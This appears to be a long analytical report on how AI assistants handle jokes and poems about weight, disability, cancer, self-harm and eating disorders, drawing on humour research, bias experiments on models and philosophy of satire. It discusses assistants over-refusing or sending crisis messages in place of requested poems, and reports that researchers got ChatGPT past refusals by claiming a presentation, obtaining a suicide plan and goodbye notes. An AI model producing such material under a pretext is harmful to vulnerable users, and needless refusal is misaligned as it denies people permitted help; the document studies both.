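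Neither experiment found an effect on dislike of fat people, belief in stereotypes or the acceptability of weight jokes. Readers of the fat jokes estimated that 54% of fat people had traits such as laziness and gluttony, compared with 55% among readers of harmless jokes. With about 90 people in each group, the true effect could range from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 6.

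This is useful evidence against the idea that a few fat jokes quickly make ordinary people more prejudiced. It is a much weaker test of prejudiced norm theory, because Burmeister and Carels didn't measure how prejudiced participants were beforehand. They tested b in the equation above, while the theory is about d. The serious insults had no effect either, so perhaps four sentences were too few to change anything. The jokes also may not have been funny enough to put anyone in a joking mood, since earlier raters had given them an average of 2.33 on a scale from 0 to 6.

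Other research suggests that attitudes to weight can change. Burmeister and Carels cite an experiment in which an episode of *The Biggest Loser*, a weight-loss contest, increased viewers' dislike of fat people. In an account published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers reported that women's implicit anti-fat attitudes were higher in the two weeks after a celebrity was publicly shamed for their weight than in the two weeks before. The largest rises followed the best-publicized events. Shaming doesn't always involve jokes, though, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment can.

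### Where weight, disability and illness belong

In a 2002 study, Christian Crandall and two colleagues asked students at the University of Kansas how acceptable it was to have negative feelings about each of 105 groups. The ratings correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with the prejudice that students admitted to. Students rated negative feelings about rapists and child abusers among the most acceptable, and negative feelings about blind and deaf people among the least. The students were young Americans of a generation ago. Admitted feelings also aren't the same as behaviour, since many people who would never admit to disliking deaf people still avoid talking to them.

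The table applies the theory to the traits this report covers. Their positions are partly guesswork, and weight is the only one of these traits studied in the experiments described above.

| Trait | How people regard open contempt | What the theory predicts for jokes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High body weight | Mixed: common in comedy, but many people call it wrong | An effect on people who already dislike fat people |
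| Blindness or deafness | Widely condemned | Unclear: Ford's team didn't test groups of this kind |
| Mental illness | Probably mixed, because many people fear it | An effect on people who already fear or dislike the mentally ill |
| Cancer | Widely condemned, though some people blame smokers | Little effect, because there is little hostility to release |

The entry for weight is debatable. If fat people are "fair game", they should be placed nearer to the terrorists, and jokes about them should have little effect. But Burmeister and Carels' own participants mostly disagreed that it is acceptable to joke about other people's weight, averaging about 2.4 on a six-point scale. Comedy writers may consider such jokes more acceptable than the public does.

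Relying on this theory alone would also give an assistant a strange policy. It could freely mock a group while everyone despised that group, but would have to stop once the contempt became controversial. A fat child in a school where everybody laughs at fat children would get the least protection, although that child is probably hurt the most. A company setting rules for its assistant therefore has to consider what a joke does to the person it mocks, as well as whether it releases prejudice in third parties.

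### From a laboratory joke to an assistant's joke

The premise about an audience is true of only some requests. A roomful of people will hear the birthday limerick, and children in the playground will hear the classroom rhyme. But many people who ask for a joke read it and never share it. When the user is the only reader, the joke can harm a third party only through how the user later behaves.

The experiments also differed from a chat because participants imagined colleagues telling the jokes and could infer what those colleagues would tolerate. Research that Burmeister and Carels cited found that people enjoyed weight jokes more when they learned that other viewers approved. Users might take an assistant's willingness to write such a joke as similar approval, especially if it calls the joke hilarious, or they might see the assistant as a tool with no opinion of fat people. An experiment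 could test this by attributing the same joke to a colleague, a book and an assistant.

The best argument for caution is that more than a billion people use AI, so an effect too small to detect in 90 people could still matter in total. But the total effect also depends on how many extra jokes people hear because assistants write them, and fat jokes are already easy to find online. The case for refusing is much stronger when the assistant supplies something the user couldn't easily find, such as forty insults tailored to one classmate.

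The evidence supports only a weak form of the conclusion. A company can justify being more careful with jokes about, say, mental illness than with jokes about baldness. But the evidence doesn't justify large differences in how often an assistant refuses friendly jokes, because the experiments used jokes that belittle a group. It also doesn't show that the gaps Kim and colleagues measured between disability, weight and wealth match differences in harm.

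### Humour and writing as ways of coping

A refusal can also do harm if the joke or poem would have helped somebody. Psychologists distinguish self-enhancing humour (staying amused when life is difficult) from self-defeating humour (running oneself down to get laughs). *The relationship between humor and women's body image concerns and eating behaviors* concludes that self-enhancing humour can benefit body image, while self-defeating humour can be harmful.

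The birthday limerick could make fun of the user's size with affection or with disgust. The study examined how women's humour relates to their feelings about their bodies, but that relationship doesn't establish which causes which. Women who already dislike their bodies may make more self-deprecating jokes. The study's finding would be a poor reason to refuse to write a limerick for a fifty-year-old's party, but it is some reason for the assistant to make the limerick warm unless the user wants it savage.

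In one of the better-known studies of humour and serious illness, published in 1993, Charles Carver and colleagues followed 59 women with early breast cancer. Women who used humour to cope were less distressed later. The sample was small, and the researchers didn't assign anyone to joke, so women who were coping well for other reasons may have found it easier to joke.

Researchers have tested expressive writing far more. In the usual experiment, which the psychologist James Pennebaker developed in the 1980s, people write about a painful experience for 15 to 20 minutes on several days, while a control group writes about something neutral. In 2006 Joanne Frattaroli combined 146 such studies and found an average benefit equivalent to a correlation of 0.075, which is real but very small. In 2015 Robert Zachariae and Mia O'Toole combined 16 trials with nearly 1,800 cancer patients and found no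 reliable overall benefit.

The evidence that such writing heals is about as thin as the evidence that jokes spread prejudice. The trials also tested people writing their own words, which a patient who receives a finished poem from an assistant hasn't done. Any benefit is more likely when the assistant helps with the patient's own draft, for example by finding a rhyme or cutting a weak verse.

People don't need a medical reason to write a poem. A patient may want a poem because it is funny, or as a response to visitors who keep calling everyone brave. The size of the health benefit would matter only if the poem also did substantial harm.

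### When the writer is the one at risk

Poems about anorexia, self-harm or mania can be dangerous without insulting anybody. Companies have separate rules for them, which work differently from rules on hate. OpenAI lists self-harm instructions among the harms its models could cause by doing what a user asks. By October 2025 the self-harm rule in its Model Spec also covered delusions and mania. The rule allowed stories and factual discussion when the user expressed no intention of self-harm, as long as the answer didn't detail methods. The October 2026 rewrite may have changed the wording.

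A hate rule protects the people a text demeans, while a self-harm rule protects whoever might act on the text, often the user. A request for a fat joke is therefore more acceptable if the user is fat, because the joke is about them, but a request for a poem praising starvation is more worrying if the user is anorexic. Contempt for a group breaks a hate rule, whereas even a tender poem can break a self-harm rule if it gives methods, encourages the act or makes it look attractive.

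Realistic details in a poem about an eating disorder can be dangerous. Some readers treat another person's lowest weight as a target, and a description of how someone hid food can teach them to do the same. In 2018 Emily Troscianko published a survey, conducted with the British charity Beat, of nearly 900 people, most of whom had experienced an eating disorder. They tended to report that fiction about eating disorders had made them worse, and some had sought it out for that purpose. The respondents volunteered and relied on memory, so the survey can't establish how common this is. Still, it supports a modest restriction. An assistant can write about the cold hands, the mother watching every forkful and the lies at dinner, but leave out weights, calorie counts and techniques. This limits the poet, but the poem usually still works.

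With mania, the danger depends less on any single text than on the user's state. A poem in the voice of someone who hasn't slept for three days and believes the traffic lights are sending messages could be excellent, and the literature of bipolar disorder contains many like it. But if a user asks for a fourth such poem at five in the morning and mentions that the messages are real, the assistant should stop adding to the excitement, even if the request for the poem is worded the same as the first.

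### Eating disorders in the "Fake Friend" tests

The best-known figures on how an assistant handles these subjects come from *Fake Friend*, a 2025 report by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The group's researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. They also wrote 60 prompts about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide, and drugs, and sent each one 20 times to the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT. They judged 66% of the answers about eating disorders harmful (264 of 400), and 44% of those about self-harm and suicide (176 of 400).

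Most of these prompts weren't requests for creative writing. The eating-disorder set consisted mainly of requests for practical help, such as ways to hide eating habits from parents, but one prompt asked for a "subliminal", a text meant to make its reader want to lose weight, in the style of a post on the social network Tumblr. The researcher, posing as a 13-year-old, began a conversation with this prompt and then mostly followed ChatGPT's own suggestions. Within nine minutes of opening the account, the researcher had a glamorous robot character with a slogan that began "SHE DOESN'T EAT". The self-harm set included three writing tasks, one of them a poem on how scars are beautiful. The 44% covers all 20 prompts in that set, so it isn't a failure rate for poems.

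In another prompt, which resembles the birthday limerick, a user asks the assistant to be very harsh with them about weight loss, to keep them on a diet. Both users ask for rudeness about their own weight, so OpenAI's abuse rule, which makes an exception for insults a user requests, would allow both. But the limerick is five lines meant to make people laugh, while the harsh messages are meant to make someone who may be starving eat less. The user's consent is a good reason to allow the insults, but it doesn't justify helping them to starve.

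In the same tests, when ChatGPT declined a request, the researchers often got an answer by claiming that it was for a presentation. ChatGPT then wrote a suicide plan and goodbye notes for an invented teenager. A reader in danger can use a plan even if it was written for a fictional character, so an assistant should consider what the text would enable. Goodbye notes are harder to judge, because a novelist might need one and it teaches no method. But refusal is clearly right when a user who claims to be 13 has been asking about overdoses.

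Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested a model that OpenAI has since replaced. They chose prompts they expected to be risky and included no harmless requests for comparison. A model that refused every poem about illness would have got a perfect score, so a company can't use the tests to judge how much caution is too much.

### A crisis message in place of a poem

*Fake Friend* includes an example of a crisis message. When a user asks how someone who cuts themselves could avoid serious injury, ChatGPT says it is sorry the user feels this way, suggests holding ice cubes or writing in a journal, and lists helplines. That is a reasonable first response to the question, but sending the same kind of message in response to a poem can be a serious mistake.

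A woman who self-harmed as a teenager might write a twelve-line poem about wearing short sleeves again at thirty and ask an assistant for help with the ending. If it replies instead with helpline numbers and recommends writing as a way to cope, which she is already doing, she gets no help with the poem and learns that the assistant mistook a poem about recovery for an emergency. Next time she may leave the scars out or describe them as somebody else's. The assistant would then have less information about her and be less likely to notice if she were ever in danger.

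Emergencies are rare among people who ask for a bleak poem, so a detector meant to find them can raise mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who ask are in immediate danger, and a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 990. It will flag 107 people, 99 of them wrongly. Any detector of a rare danger can have this problem.

The assistant can usually help with the poem's ending and also ask how the user is doing, so a false alarm means only one slightly awkward sentence. If it had to choose between the poem and the helpline, 99 false alarms might be justified, because missing an emergency is far worse than losing a poem. It does have to choose when the poem itself would do damage, for instance if it is a farewell the user means to send tonight or if it describes a method. Then the assistant should leave the poem and talk to the person.

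### Testing the ward poem

The ward poem, in the voice of a chemotherapy patient, needn't belittle anybody. Some readers may be offended that anyone jokes about cancer, but they didn't request the poem. The audience is unlikely to treat cancer patients worse after reading it, since few people feel hostility toward them that a joke could release.

The user may be ill, frightened or recently bereaved. People in chemotherapy have an obvious reason to think about death, so a joke about it is weak evidence that they want to die. The assistant should write the poem, keep it bleak and leave out the helpline number. It doesn't need to ask whether the user is the patient, because it would write much the same poem for a nurse or a novelist.

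If the user adds that they have been saving up their morphine, the assistant should respond to that before anything else. If the user wants the patient in the poem to explain how many tablets would be fatal, the assistant should leave out the number, even in a comic rhyme. If the patient has anorexia instead of cancer, the assistant can still be funny about the ward, the weighing scales and the nurse who counts the peas, but it shouldn't give the patient's weight.

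## Who tells the joke and who is its target

A fat man can get a laugh with a joke about his size that would make the same audience wince if his thin boss told it. Many comedians and critics explain the difference with the rule that comedy should punch up and never down. The rule could give an assistant a reason to treat jokes about weight differently from jokes about wealth. But applying it requires knowing who is joking, and an assistant usually has to take the user's word for that.

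### The case against punching down

In a 1991 magazine interview quoted in Anarchaserver's *Punching up*, the American columnist Molly Ivins called satire "the weapon of the powerless against the powerful" and said that aiming it at the powerless was cruel and vulgar.

The philosopher Claire Horisk offers a fuller argument, based on harm. Horisk (2024), in *Dangerous jokes*, reasons roughly as follows:

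1. Negative stereotypes help to keep some groups at an unjust disadvantage.
2. A joke that relies on such a stereotype passes it on, even if the joker never states it.
3. People who are amused examine what they hear less critically.
4. A joke about a powerful group, such as doctors, also passes on a stereotype, but adds to no unjust disadvantage.
5. So a joke about a disadvantaged group is worse than a similar joke about a powerful one.

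Horisk's argument applies fairly well to jokes about weight, since an employer who believes that fat people are lazy may not hire them. It applies less well to the classroom rhyme, which may not contain a stereotype and would be just as cruel if the pupil were a rich boy with big ears. A joke can also be wrong because it is bullying, which Horisk's argument does not explain.

The claim that a joke passes on its stereotype depends on how jokes communicate. "Sally ate some of the cake" suggests that she left some, almost regardless of who says it or where. Philosophers call this a generalized conversational implicature, and Horisk thinks belittling jokes work the same way. McGowan (2024), in a review also titled *Dangerous Jokes*, admires the book but doubts this part. Horisk's evidence is that a joker can reinforce or cancel the suggestion, but speakers can also do that with suggestions that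 depend on the particular occasion. McGowan thinks narrative jokes, with their richer context, may make suggestions of this second kind.

The dispute matters because an assistant can read the joke but often doesn't know who is telling it or who the audience is. Reading the joke is enough to find a stereotype that comes with the words, but not one that depends on the occasion.

The experiments on jokes and prejudice give only modest support to the claim about amused audiences.

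There is better evidence that audiences disapprove of punching down. Betz and DiDonato (2024), in *Downward-punching disparagement humor harms interpersonal impressions and trust*, ran two experiments, one with a sexist joke (161 participants) and one with a joke between a boss and an employee (331). Participants saw jokers who punched down as less competent, lower in status and less trustworthy. These findings concern the joker's reputation and don't establish that the jokes hurt anyone, but they give an assistant a good reason to warn someone whose wedding speech makes fun of the waiters.

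### Power on more than one scale

Critics of the rule mostly object that people can't be ranked neatly. deBoer, in *There is No Such Thing as "Punching Up" or "Punching Down"*, gives the example of university teachers on insecure contracts, who grade students but have reason to fear students' complaints. The Ethics Centre's *Punching up* says it is easy to identify who is at the top of the hierarchy but increasingly difficult to rank everyone else. Hietalahti (2024), in *Humanistic Ethics of Humor*, calls the rule well-intentioned but argues that hierarchies are too fluid for it to hold universally. Hietalahti would also ask whether a joke includes or excludes people.

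The philosopher David Shoemaker goes further, according to The Critic's *Can jokes in terrible taste ever be funny?* (2024), a review of his book *Wisecracks*. He thinks no one can decide who is up and who is down without relying on an ideology. Many people despise neo-Nazis, he points out, but that doesn't protect them from mockery. Horisk can answer that example, because contempt for neo-Nazis isn't unjust. Shoemaker's other example, an academic who makes fun of evangelical Christians at a university where they have low status, is harder to answer, because people with different politics will disagree about whether that low status is unjust.

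Suppose a comedian who can't pay the rent jokes about a rich executive who uses a wheelchair. A joke about the executive's bonus is about wealth, where the executive has the advantage. A joke about the wheelchair uses a stereotype that also affects other wheelchair users, most of whom are not rich. The trait the joke uses is what matters, so nobody has to decide which of the two people is more powerful overall. Defenders of the rule can accept this. *Uproarious*, a Wellesley Centers for Women review of a book by Cynthia and Julie Willett, quotes their view that jokers and targets have "varying sources of status".

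This approach doesn't solve every case. The Critic reports that Shoemaker also discusses Donald Trump, who many psychologists have suggested may have a narcissistic disorder, which they regard as a disability. If boasting is a symptom, a joke about a president's boasting is about both power and a disability. A rule based only on the trait might exempt the president from such jokes, which would be absurd.

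A joke can also mention a disadvantaged group but target someone else. In a sketch where a wheelchair user waits at the foot of the town hall steps for a meeting about access, the target is the council. Electric Literature's *Charlie Hebdo and the Question of Comedy Punching Up or Down* notes that it isn't always clear whether a joke punches up or down. Its example is Charlie Hebdo, the French magazine whose cartoons some readers saw as attacks on religious authority and others as attacks on a minority.

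### What an exemption can cost

A blind guest at a wedding may feel spared or left out if the best man teases everyone else at the top table. In *Living a Wisecracking Life*, an interview with the comedian Will Franken, Shoemaker argues that mockery among friends is often a sign of belonging, and that withholding it from disabled people would "further disable them". He would therefore allow people to mock anyone for any feature in certain contexts, especially loving ones.

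Shoemaker writes about banter between people who know each other, and says professional comedy has different aims. His argument supports helping the best man, who knows the guest, but gives little support for helping a stranger who wants a page of jokes about blind people. He would also replace the image of punching up or down with "piling on". If that means counting how many people are already attacking someone, it explains what is wrong with the classroom rhyme better than the pupil's social rank does.

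Illness can bring the same kind of exclusion. The Critic reports that when Shoemaker had aggressive prostate cancer, he could take a little sympathy but mainly wanted friends to say things like "C'mon out for a drink, you're not dead yet." A friend who asked an assistant for a card in that spirit couldn't use a verse about courage. Plenty of patients would hate the joke, but the friend is much better placed than the assistant to know whether this one would.

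### Jokes about oneself and about one's own group

The only certain target of self-mockery is the person telling the joke, who has agreed to it, while in-group humour also involves people who haven't. A fat comedian who says "I get out of breath chewing" is making fun of one person, but one who says that fat people are too lazy to chew is talking about millions of others. The shared group can also be too broad to make someone an insider. A deaf comedian has no special standing to joke about Down syndrome, although deafness and Down syndrome both count as disabilities.

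McGowan reports that Horisk thinks the evidence contradicts the common view that a joke about one's own group is harmless. An outsider's joke breaks a social norm, which puts listeners on their guard, but a self-disparaging joke doesn't, so the audience may accept the stereotype more readily. If so, the birthday limerick could reinforce the belief that fat people are greedy more than the same verse from a thin guest would. That is a reason to base the limerick on something other than greed, such as a fight with a deckchair, but not much of a reason to refuse to write it, because nothing suggests that five lines at a party have a large effect.

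Some comedians have worried that self-mockery harms the joker. Chris Farley, a fat American comedian, became famous in 1990 for a television sketch in which he danced shirtless, competing with the actor Patrick Swayze for a job as a stripper. Farley died of an overdose in 1997, and his colleague Chris Rock later called the sketch one of the things that killed him. Nobody can prove that, but Rock had seen up close what audiences wanted from Farley. In the 2018 show *Nanette*, the Australian comedian Hannah Gadsby gave up self-deprecating jokes, saying that when someone already on the margins tells them, they are humiliation and not humility. Gadsby was speaking mainly about being gay, but the argument also applies to weight and disability.

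Other performers joke about their own trait to mock someone else. Tina Friml, a comedian with cerebral palsy, says one advantage of being a disabled comic is that audiences find everything she does inspiring, so she can't lose (Stimpunks, 2026). Her target is the people who would applaud her for doing ordinary things. In an opinion piece carried by ABC 17 News, the journalist s.e. smith recommends performers with Down syndrome, such as the drag troupe Drag Syndrome, to anyone who wants jokes about it, because these performers tell the jokes themselves.

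These views conflict less than they seem to. Gadsby objects to jokes in which audience members laugh at the comedian for being the kind of person they already look down on, while in Friml's joke they laugh at their own habits. An assistant writing self-mockery for a user can try for jokes like Friml's, but a user who just wants to be called enormous is entitled to that too.

### How models judged identical jokes

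Kim and colleagues tested how the speaker's identity affects a model's interpretation of an existing joke. Two annotators selected 400 jokes that mention no identity, 100 in each of four styles: affiliative (friendly), aggressive, self-enhancing and self-defeating. The researchers put each joke into a sentence in which one person tells it to another, such as an able-bodied person to a physically disabled one, and then swapped the speaker and listener. Five models, the same as in the refusal experiment except for a different version of Grok, classified the joke's style and labelled the speaker's intent as benign, malicious or uncertain.

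Kim and colleagues score a malicious judgement as 1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1. If V(A→B) is the score when A tells a joke to B, and H is the set of jokes, their measure of bias is the average change when the two people swap places:

$$B_{\text{diff}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\left[V(A\to B)-V(B\to A)\right]$$

The models judged jokes malicious 46.2% of the time when an able-bodied person told them to a physically disabled person, and 21.4% of the time when the roles were reversed. The bias score was 0.501. This gap of 24.8 percentage points would give a score of 0.496 if the models had never answered "uncertain", so they evidently almost never did. Yet "uncertain" is often the best answer when a stranger tells a joke that has nothing to do with disability.

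The models labelled jokes aggressive 41.6% of the time when a skinny person told them to a fat person, and 24.7% when the roles were reversed. They labelled jokes self-defeating 29.9% of the time when the speaker was fat and 20.5% when the speaker was skinny. Each style made up a quarter of the jokes, so the correct share for each label was 25%. The models therefore labelled too many of skinny people's jokes aggressive and slightly too many of fat people's jokes self-defeating. An assistant with the same bias might treat a fat user's ordinary joke as a sign of low self-esteem and reply with reassurance.

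Horisk's argument can't justify these gaps, because the jokes conveyed no stereotype about either person. Kim and colleagues object to confident verdicts on so little evidence, though they don't think models should treat every pairing identically. The bias was usually worse when the joke was about a third group. When a white person told a black person a joke about Chinese people, the models judged it malicious 73.1% of the time, compared with 44.3% when the roles were reversed. Between fat and skinny people, adding a third group increased the bias in three models but reduced it in Claude and DeepSeek.

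Claude also gave the joke-teller's wealth more weight than their sex. In a smaller test of two models, it judged rich women joking to poor men more harshly than poor men joking to rich women. GPT-4o leaned the same way, but its result could be due to chance.

### Friends, bosses and subordinates

In another experiment, the models played the listener and replied to jokes that belittle a group. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for warmth towards the joke. The jokes came from a friend over dinner, from a boss or a subordinate at a work lunch, or from someone with no stated relationship to the listener. The table shows the average of the five models' published scores for speakers and listeners who differed only in sex, race or wealth.

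| Who tells the joke | Privileged speaker, marginalized listener | Marginalized speaker, privileged listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A friend | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| A boss, to a subordinate | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| No relationship stated | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| A subordinate, to a boss | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that friendship weakens the effect of privilege, but in these averages it mainly makes every joke more welcome and leaves the gap between the columns at about 0.4 points. Jokes told to a boss, in the last row, were the least welcome, which is surprising if the models follow the rule about punching up. The models may have been predicting how a boss would react to cheek from an employee rather than judging whether the joke was wrong.

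Weight and disability appear only in a version where each person had ten traits, so their separate effects are unknown. In that version, human raters scored how warmly a sample of the models' replies received the joke. Their scores showed a gap of 0.78 points, compared with 1.16 in GPT-4o's scores. This supports GPT-4o's reading of the replies but doesn't show how the raters themselves would react to the jokes. Kim and colleagues nonetheless take it as a sign that people share the models' tendency.

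### What a stated identity changes

Models have changed their answers when a user briefly stated an identity. In the refusal experiment, naming a blind speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 percentage points on average, compared with naming no speaker. Jokes about other blind people probably account for much of this drop, since refusals of those jokes fell by 21 to 41 points in every model except Grok. When the target was able-bodied, naming a blind speaker still lowered refusals by 30 points in DeepSeek and about 19 in Claude, but by about 1 in Gemini and Grok.

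Kim and colleagues object that this leniency treats blind people as weak. It may just reflect the common view that people can joke about themselves. AI assistants refused almost every kind of in-group joke less often, including white people's jokes about white people.

An older study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), found that a user's identity could affect refusals even when it had nothing to do with the request. GPT-3.5 read a short biography of an invented user and then responded to a sensitive request. It refused conservative political requests 76% of the time when the user was liberal and 44% when the user was conservative. It refused liberal requests 68% of the time for conservatives and 40% for liberals. Women got more refusals than men when they asked for censored information, such as how people cheat on tests, and supporters of the Los Angeles Chargers,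 an American football team, got more than most other fans. The results for censored information are less certain, because refusal rates also varied between different biographies of the same kind of person.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and none of the requests was for a joke. Kim and colleagues' experiment is the closest newer test, since some of its templates begin with "I am a" followed by an identity. Breunig's *ChatGPT Heard About Eagles Fans* adds an anecdote from 2025. ChatGPT had refused to draw a comic, but drew it after Breunig claimed to be a proud Philadelphia Eagles fan and told it to try again. This single success proves little, because "try again" might have worked without the claim.

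### Whether to take the user's word

An assistant has only the user's word for who will tell a joke and who its target is. A theatre audience can see that a comedian is fat, and friends at a birthday party know who the joke is about. Once the assistant has written the joke, anyone can copy it. The assistant also has no body and has never been ill, so it can't make in-group jokes in its own voice. If a user says "tell me a fat joke", there may be no fat person in the conversation.

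The assistant's position is most like a ghostwriter's. Thin writers have written fat jokes for fat comedians since television began, and any permission to make those jokes comes from the performer. Unlike the assistant, however, a ghostwriter has usually met the performer.

Demanding proof would be worse than the problem. A user would have to send a photograph or a diagnosis to get a limerick, and liars could send someone else's. The assistant can instead weigh what happens if the claim is true against what happens if it is false. Let q be the chance that the claim is false, b the benefit to an honest user and h the harm a dishonest one could do with the text. Writing the piece is worthwhile when

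$$(1-q)\,b>q\,h$$

If one in twenty users who claim to have the condition they want to joke about is lying, refusing is better only if the harm of helping a liar is more than 19 times the benefit of helping an honest user. Nobody seems to have measured how often users lie about this. The harm should include only what the assistant adds, which is very little for a generic fat joke.

For the birthday limerick, the assistant should take the user's word. If the user is lying, the likely result is one more mild fat joke. The assistant can reduce that risk by asking for the user's name and a story or two. A limerick about Dave, his fiftieth birthday and the trampoline he broke in Cornwall is funnier to Dave's friends and of little use for mocking anyone else.

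But Dave's consent justifies the limerick, not the user's weight. If Dave's thin wife asks for it because he wants to be roasted, his agreement counts as much as if he had typed the request himself. And if a fat user wants verses to humiliate a fat colleague, the user's weight shouldn't make the request any more acceptable. The models that became much more lenient when a fat person joked about a fat person may have been responding to group membership when they should have responded to consent.

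The assistant should not write the classroom rhyme, whoever the user claims to be, because the user has said it is for taunting a pupil. If the user then claims to be the pupil, that might be true, since a boy may want to hear the worst before his classmates think of it. But a chant aimed at him would do him little good and would be useful to a bully. The assistant could instead write him a comeback, or a verse in his own voice about how everyone has to wait for his punchlines. If the user is actually the bully, the poem he gets will still make the boy sound quick and funny.

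## Satire, a character's voice and the author's endorsement

The narrator of a satire is often an invented character, and the author may want readers to think him a fool. People who argue about who may tell a joke usually assume instead that the teller means it. The narrator of the clinic sketch sneers at fat customers throughout, so an assistant that judged the sketch by its narrator would refuse to write it. To judge it by its author, the assistant needs some way to tell from the text whether the author agrees with the narrator.

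### Narrators who are wrong

*Unreliability* (Shen, 2011) traces the usual account of unreliable narration to the American critic Wayne Booth. In Booth's terms, every story has an "implied author", the outlook that a reader infers from the work as a whole. A narrator is unreliable if he doesn't speak in line with that outlook.

A narrator can report the facts correctly but misunderstand what they mean. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Oil of Dog", a boy helps his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, and he thinks nature provided the river for that purpose. The narrator of the clinic sketch could likewise quote the customers word for word but draw stupid conclusions about them.

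Shen lists several signs that a narrator is unreliable: facts that contradict him, an outcome that doesn't match his account, other characters who see things differently, and contradictions in his own language. A sketch of several pages has room for all of these, but a one-line joke has room for one at most. The philosopher Berys Gaut similarly argues in *Just Joking* (1998) that a novel is long enough for readers to gather evidence of its attitudes, whereas the attitude behind a joke depends heavily on who tells it and how. The clinic sketch should therefore be easier to judge than a fat joke, although most of the moderation filters that Proebsting and colleagues tested made more mistakes on longer texts.

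People can also entertain an attitude without holding it. Gaut's example is the dead-baby joke, which loving parents tell without being in favour of killing babies. The same joke stops being funny when a child molester tells it. When nobody knows who is telling a joke, Gaut suggests imagining the speaker it is most reasonable to infer from the words. An assistant writing for a stranger has to do something like this.

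The method depends on what the person doing the imagining knows. Gaut thinks one pun about a leper is in bad taste but not ethically bad, because leprosy is so rare in the West that the teller probably has no real attitude to people who have it. But doctors still diagnose well over 100,000 new cases a year, many in India and Brazil, and assistants have users there.

### Swift's proposal and Montagu's insult

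Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the Pretense Theory of Irony*, argue that an ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgement talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to see through the pretence. Defenders of a rival theory, in which the ironist echoes a thought to mock it, doubted that pretence explains everyday irony but conceded that it might describe parody. In *On the Pretense Theory of Irony in Jonathan Swift's "A Modest Proposal"*, Danielyan applies the theory to Swift's famous parody.

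In 1729 Ireland was very poor, and pamphleteers kept publishing schemes to fix it. In *A Modest Proposal*, Swift pretends to be one of them. His proposer recommends that poor families sell their one-year-old children as meat. He is calm and public-spirited, and he supports his plan with arithmetic. Of the 120,000 children born to the poor each year, he says, the country should keep 20,000 for breeding and sell the rest. He calls a mother a "dam", a word for livestock, well before he proposes eating children.

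Swift then lets the proposer say more than he means to. The proposer admits that the meat will be expensive and so will suit landlords, who have "already devoured most of the Parents". When friends worry about poor people who are old, ill or disabled, he tells them not to, because these people are dying "as fast as can be reasonably expected". Swift uses that remark to accuse everybody who is letting them die, though out of context it is as cruel about disabled people as anything a user is likely to request.

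Near the end of *A Modest Proposal*, the proposer forbids anyone to mention other remedies, such as taxing absentee landlords or teaching other landlords to show some mercy. Swift had argued for several of these under his own name or in other pamphlets, so readers who knew his work could find his real opinion among the remedies the proposer rejects.

Swift shares some of the proposer's sneers, though. The proposer remarks that Ireland would be no worse off if it ate certain "plump young girls" who go to the theatre in foreign clothes they can't pay for. Swift objected to the clothes too. The forbidden remedies include curing women's vanity, and in a letter to the poet Alexander Pope that year he complained that Irish women were too proud to wear Irish cloth. An ironic frame shows that the author rejects the plan as a whole, but he may still agree with some of the insults.

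Pope himself was the victim of a poem with no such frame. He was four foot six and hunchbacked, probably because of tuberculosis of the spine in childhood. He and Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had been friends, but they fell out and he attacked her repeatedly in print. She replied in 1733 with *Verses Addressed to the Imitator of the First Satire*, perhaps written with help from Lord Hervey, another of Pope's targets.

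Much of the poem is good, ordinary literary abuse. Montagu writes that satire should cut like a razor and that Pope's is an oyster knife. But she also claims that heaven was just to give "such a Soul to such a Form", and she ends by calling his back the "Emblem of thy crooked Mind", a mark like the one God put on Cain. Nothing in the poem contradicts this or makes its speaker look foolish. Montagu wants readers to agree that Pope deserves his body, which is the idea of "just retribution" that Goffman found in people's reactions to disability. Pope is the only target, but the insult works only if a bent spine is evidence of bad character, which would apply to everyone else who has one.

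Swift depicts contempt, by giving it to a man whom readers learn to despise. Montagu invites it.

### Whether cruelty makes the writing worse

Philosophers disagree about whether Montagu's cruelty is also a fault in her poem as a poem. Gaut thinks it is. His view, ethicism, is that a work is worse as art to the extent that it expresses unethical attitudes, though it may still be excellent overall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art* sets out his main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

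1. A work expresses an attitude by calling for certain responses, such as amusement at a man's back.
2. If a response would be unethical, the audience has a reason not to give it.
3. A work has partly failed if its audience has a reason not to respond as it requires.
4. The responses a work calls for matter to its quality as art, so this is an artistic failure.

Noël Carroll objects that the second and third steps confuse two kinds of reason. A joke can be perfectly constructed to amuse even when it would be wrong to laugh, so it has a moral fault but no comic one. *Beyond a Joke* defends Gaut by arguing that people can be amused only by something they appraise as benign. If so, anyone who recognizes real malice in a joke will find it less funny. This doesn't seem to fit everyone's experience, since plenty of people laugh at a joke and are then ashamed of laughing. Gaut can answer that "funny"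 means deserving amusement, not just causing it, so even if the Romans laughed when animals tore slaves apart, that doesn't make it funny.

Carroll's own position, moderate moralism, is that a moral fault is also an artistic one when it stops a morally sensitive audience from responding as the work needs them to. Such an audience may admire the camerawork in the Nazi film *Triumph of the Will*, but they can't share the admiration for Hitler on which the film depends. James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean object that an immoral outlook isn't enough on its own to prove either fault, so it can't be the common reason for both. Carroll replies that it only needs to be central to explaining both.

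Anderson and Dean defend moderate autonomism, the view that people can judge art morally but that the judgment never changes a work's value as art. Carroll objects that many works can't function without the audience's moral sense. A reader who saw nothing wrong with eating children, for example, would take Swift's pamphlet as a dull economic proposal. Anderson and Dean can grant that art involves moral knowledge, but they ask why the value of that knowledge should count as aesthetic. Bárány (2025), in *Interakció és autonómia*, argues that even people who believe in the autonomy of art should be moderate moralists, so the two camps may be closer than they sound.

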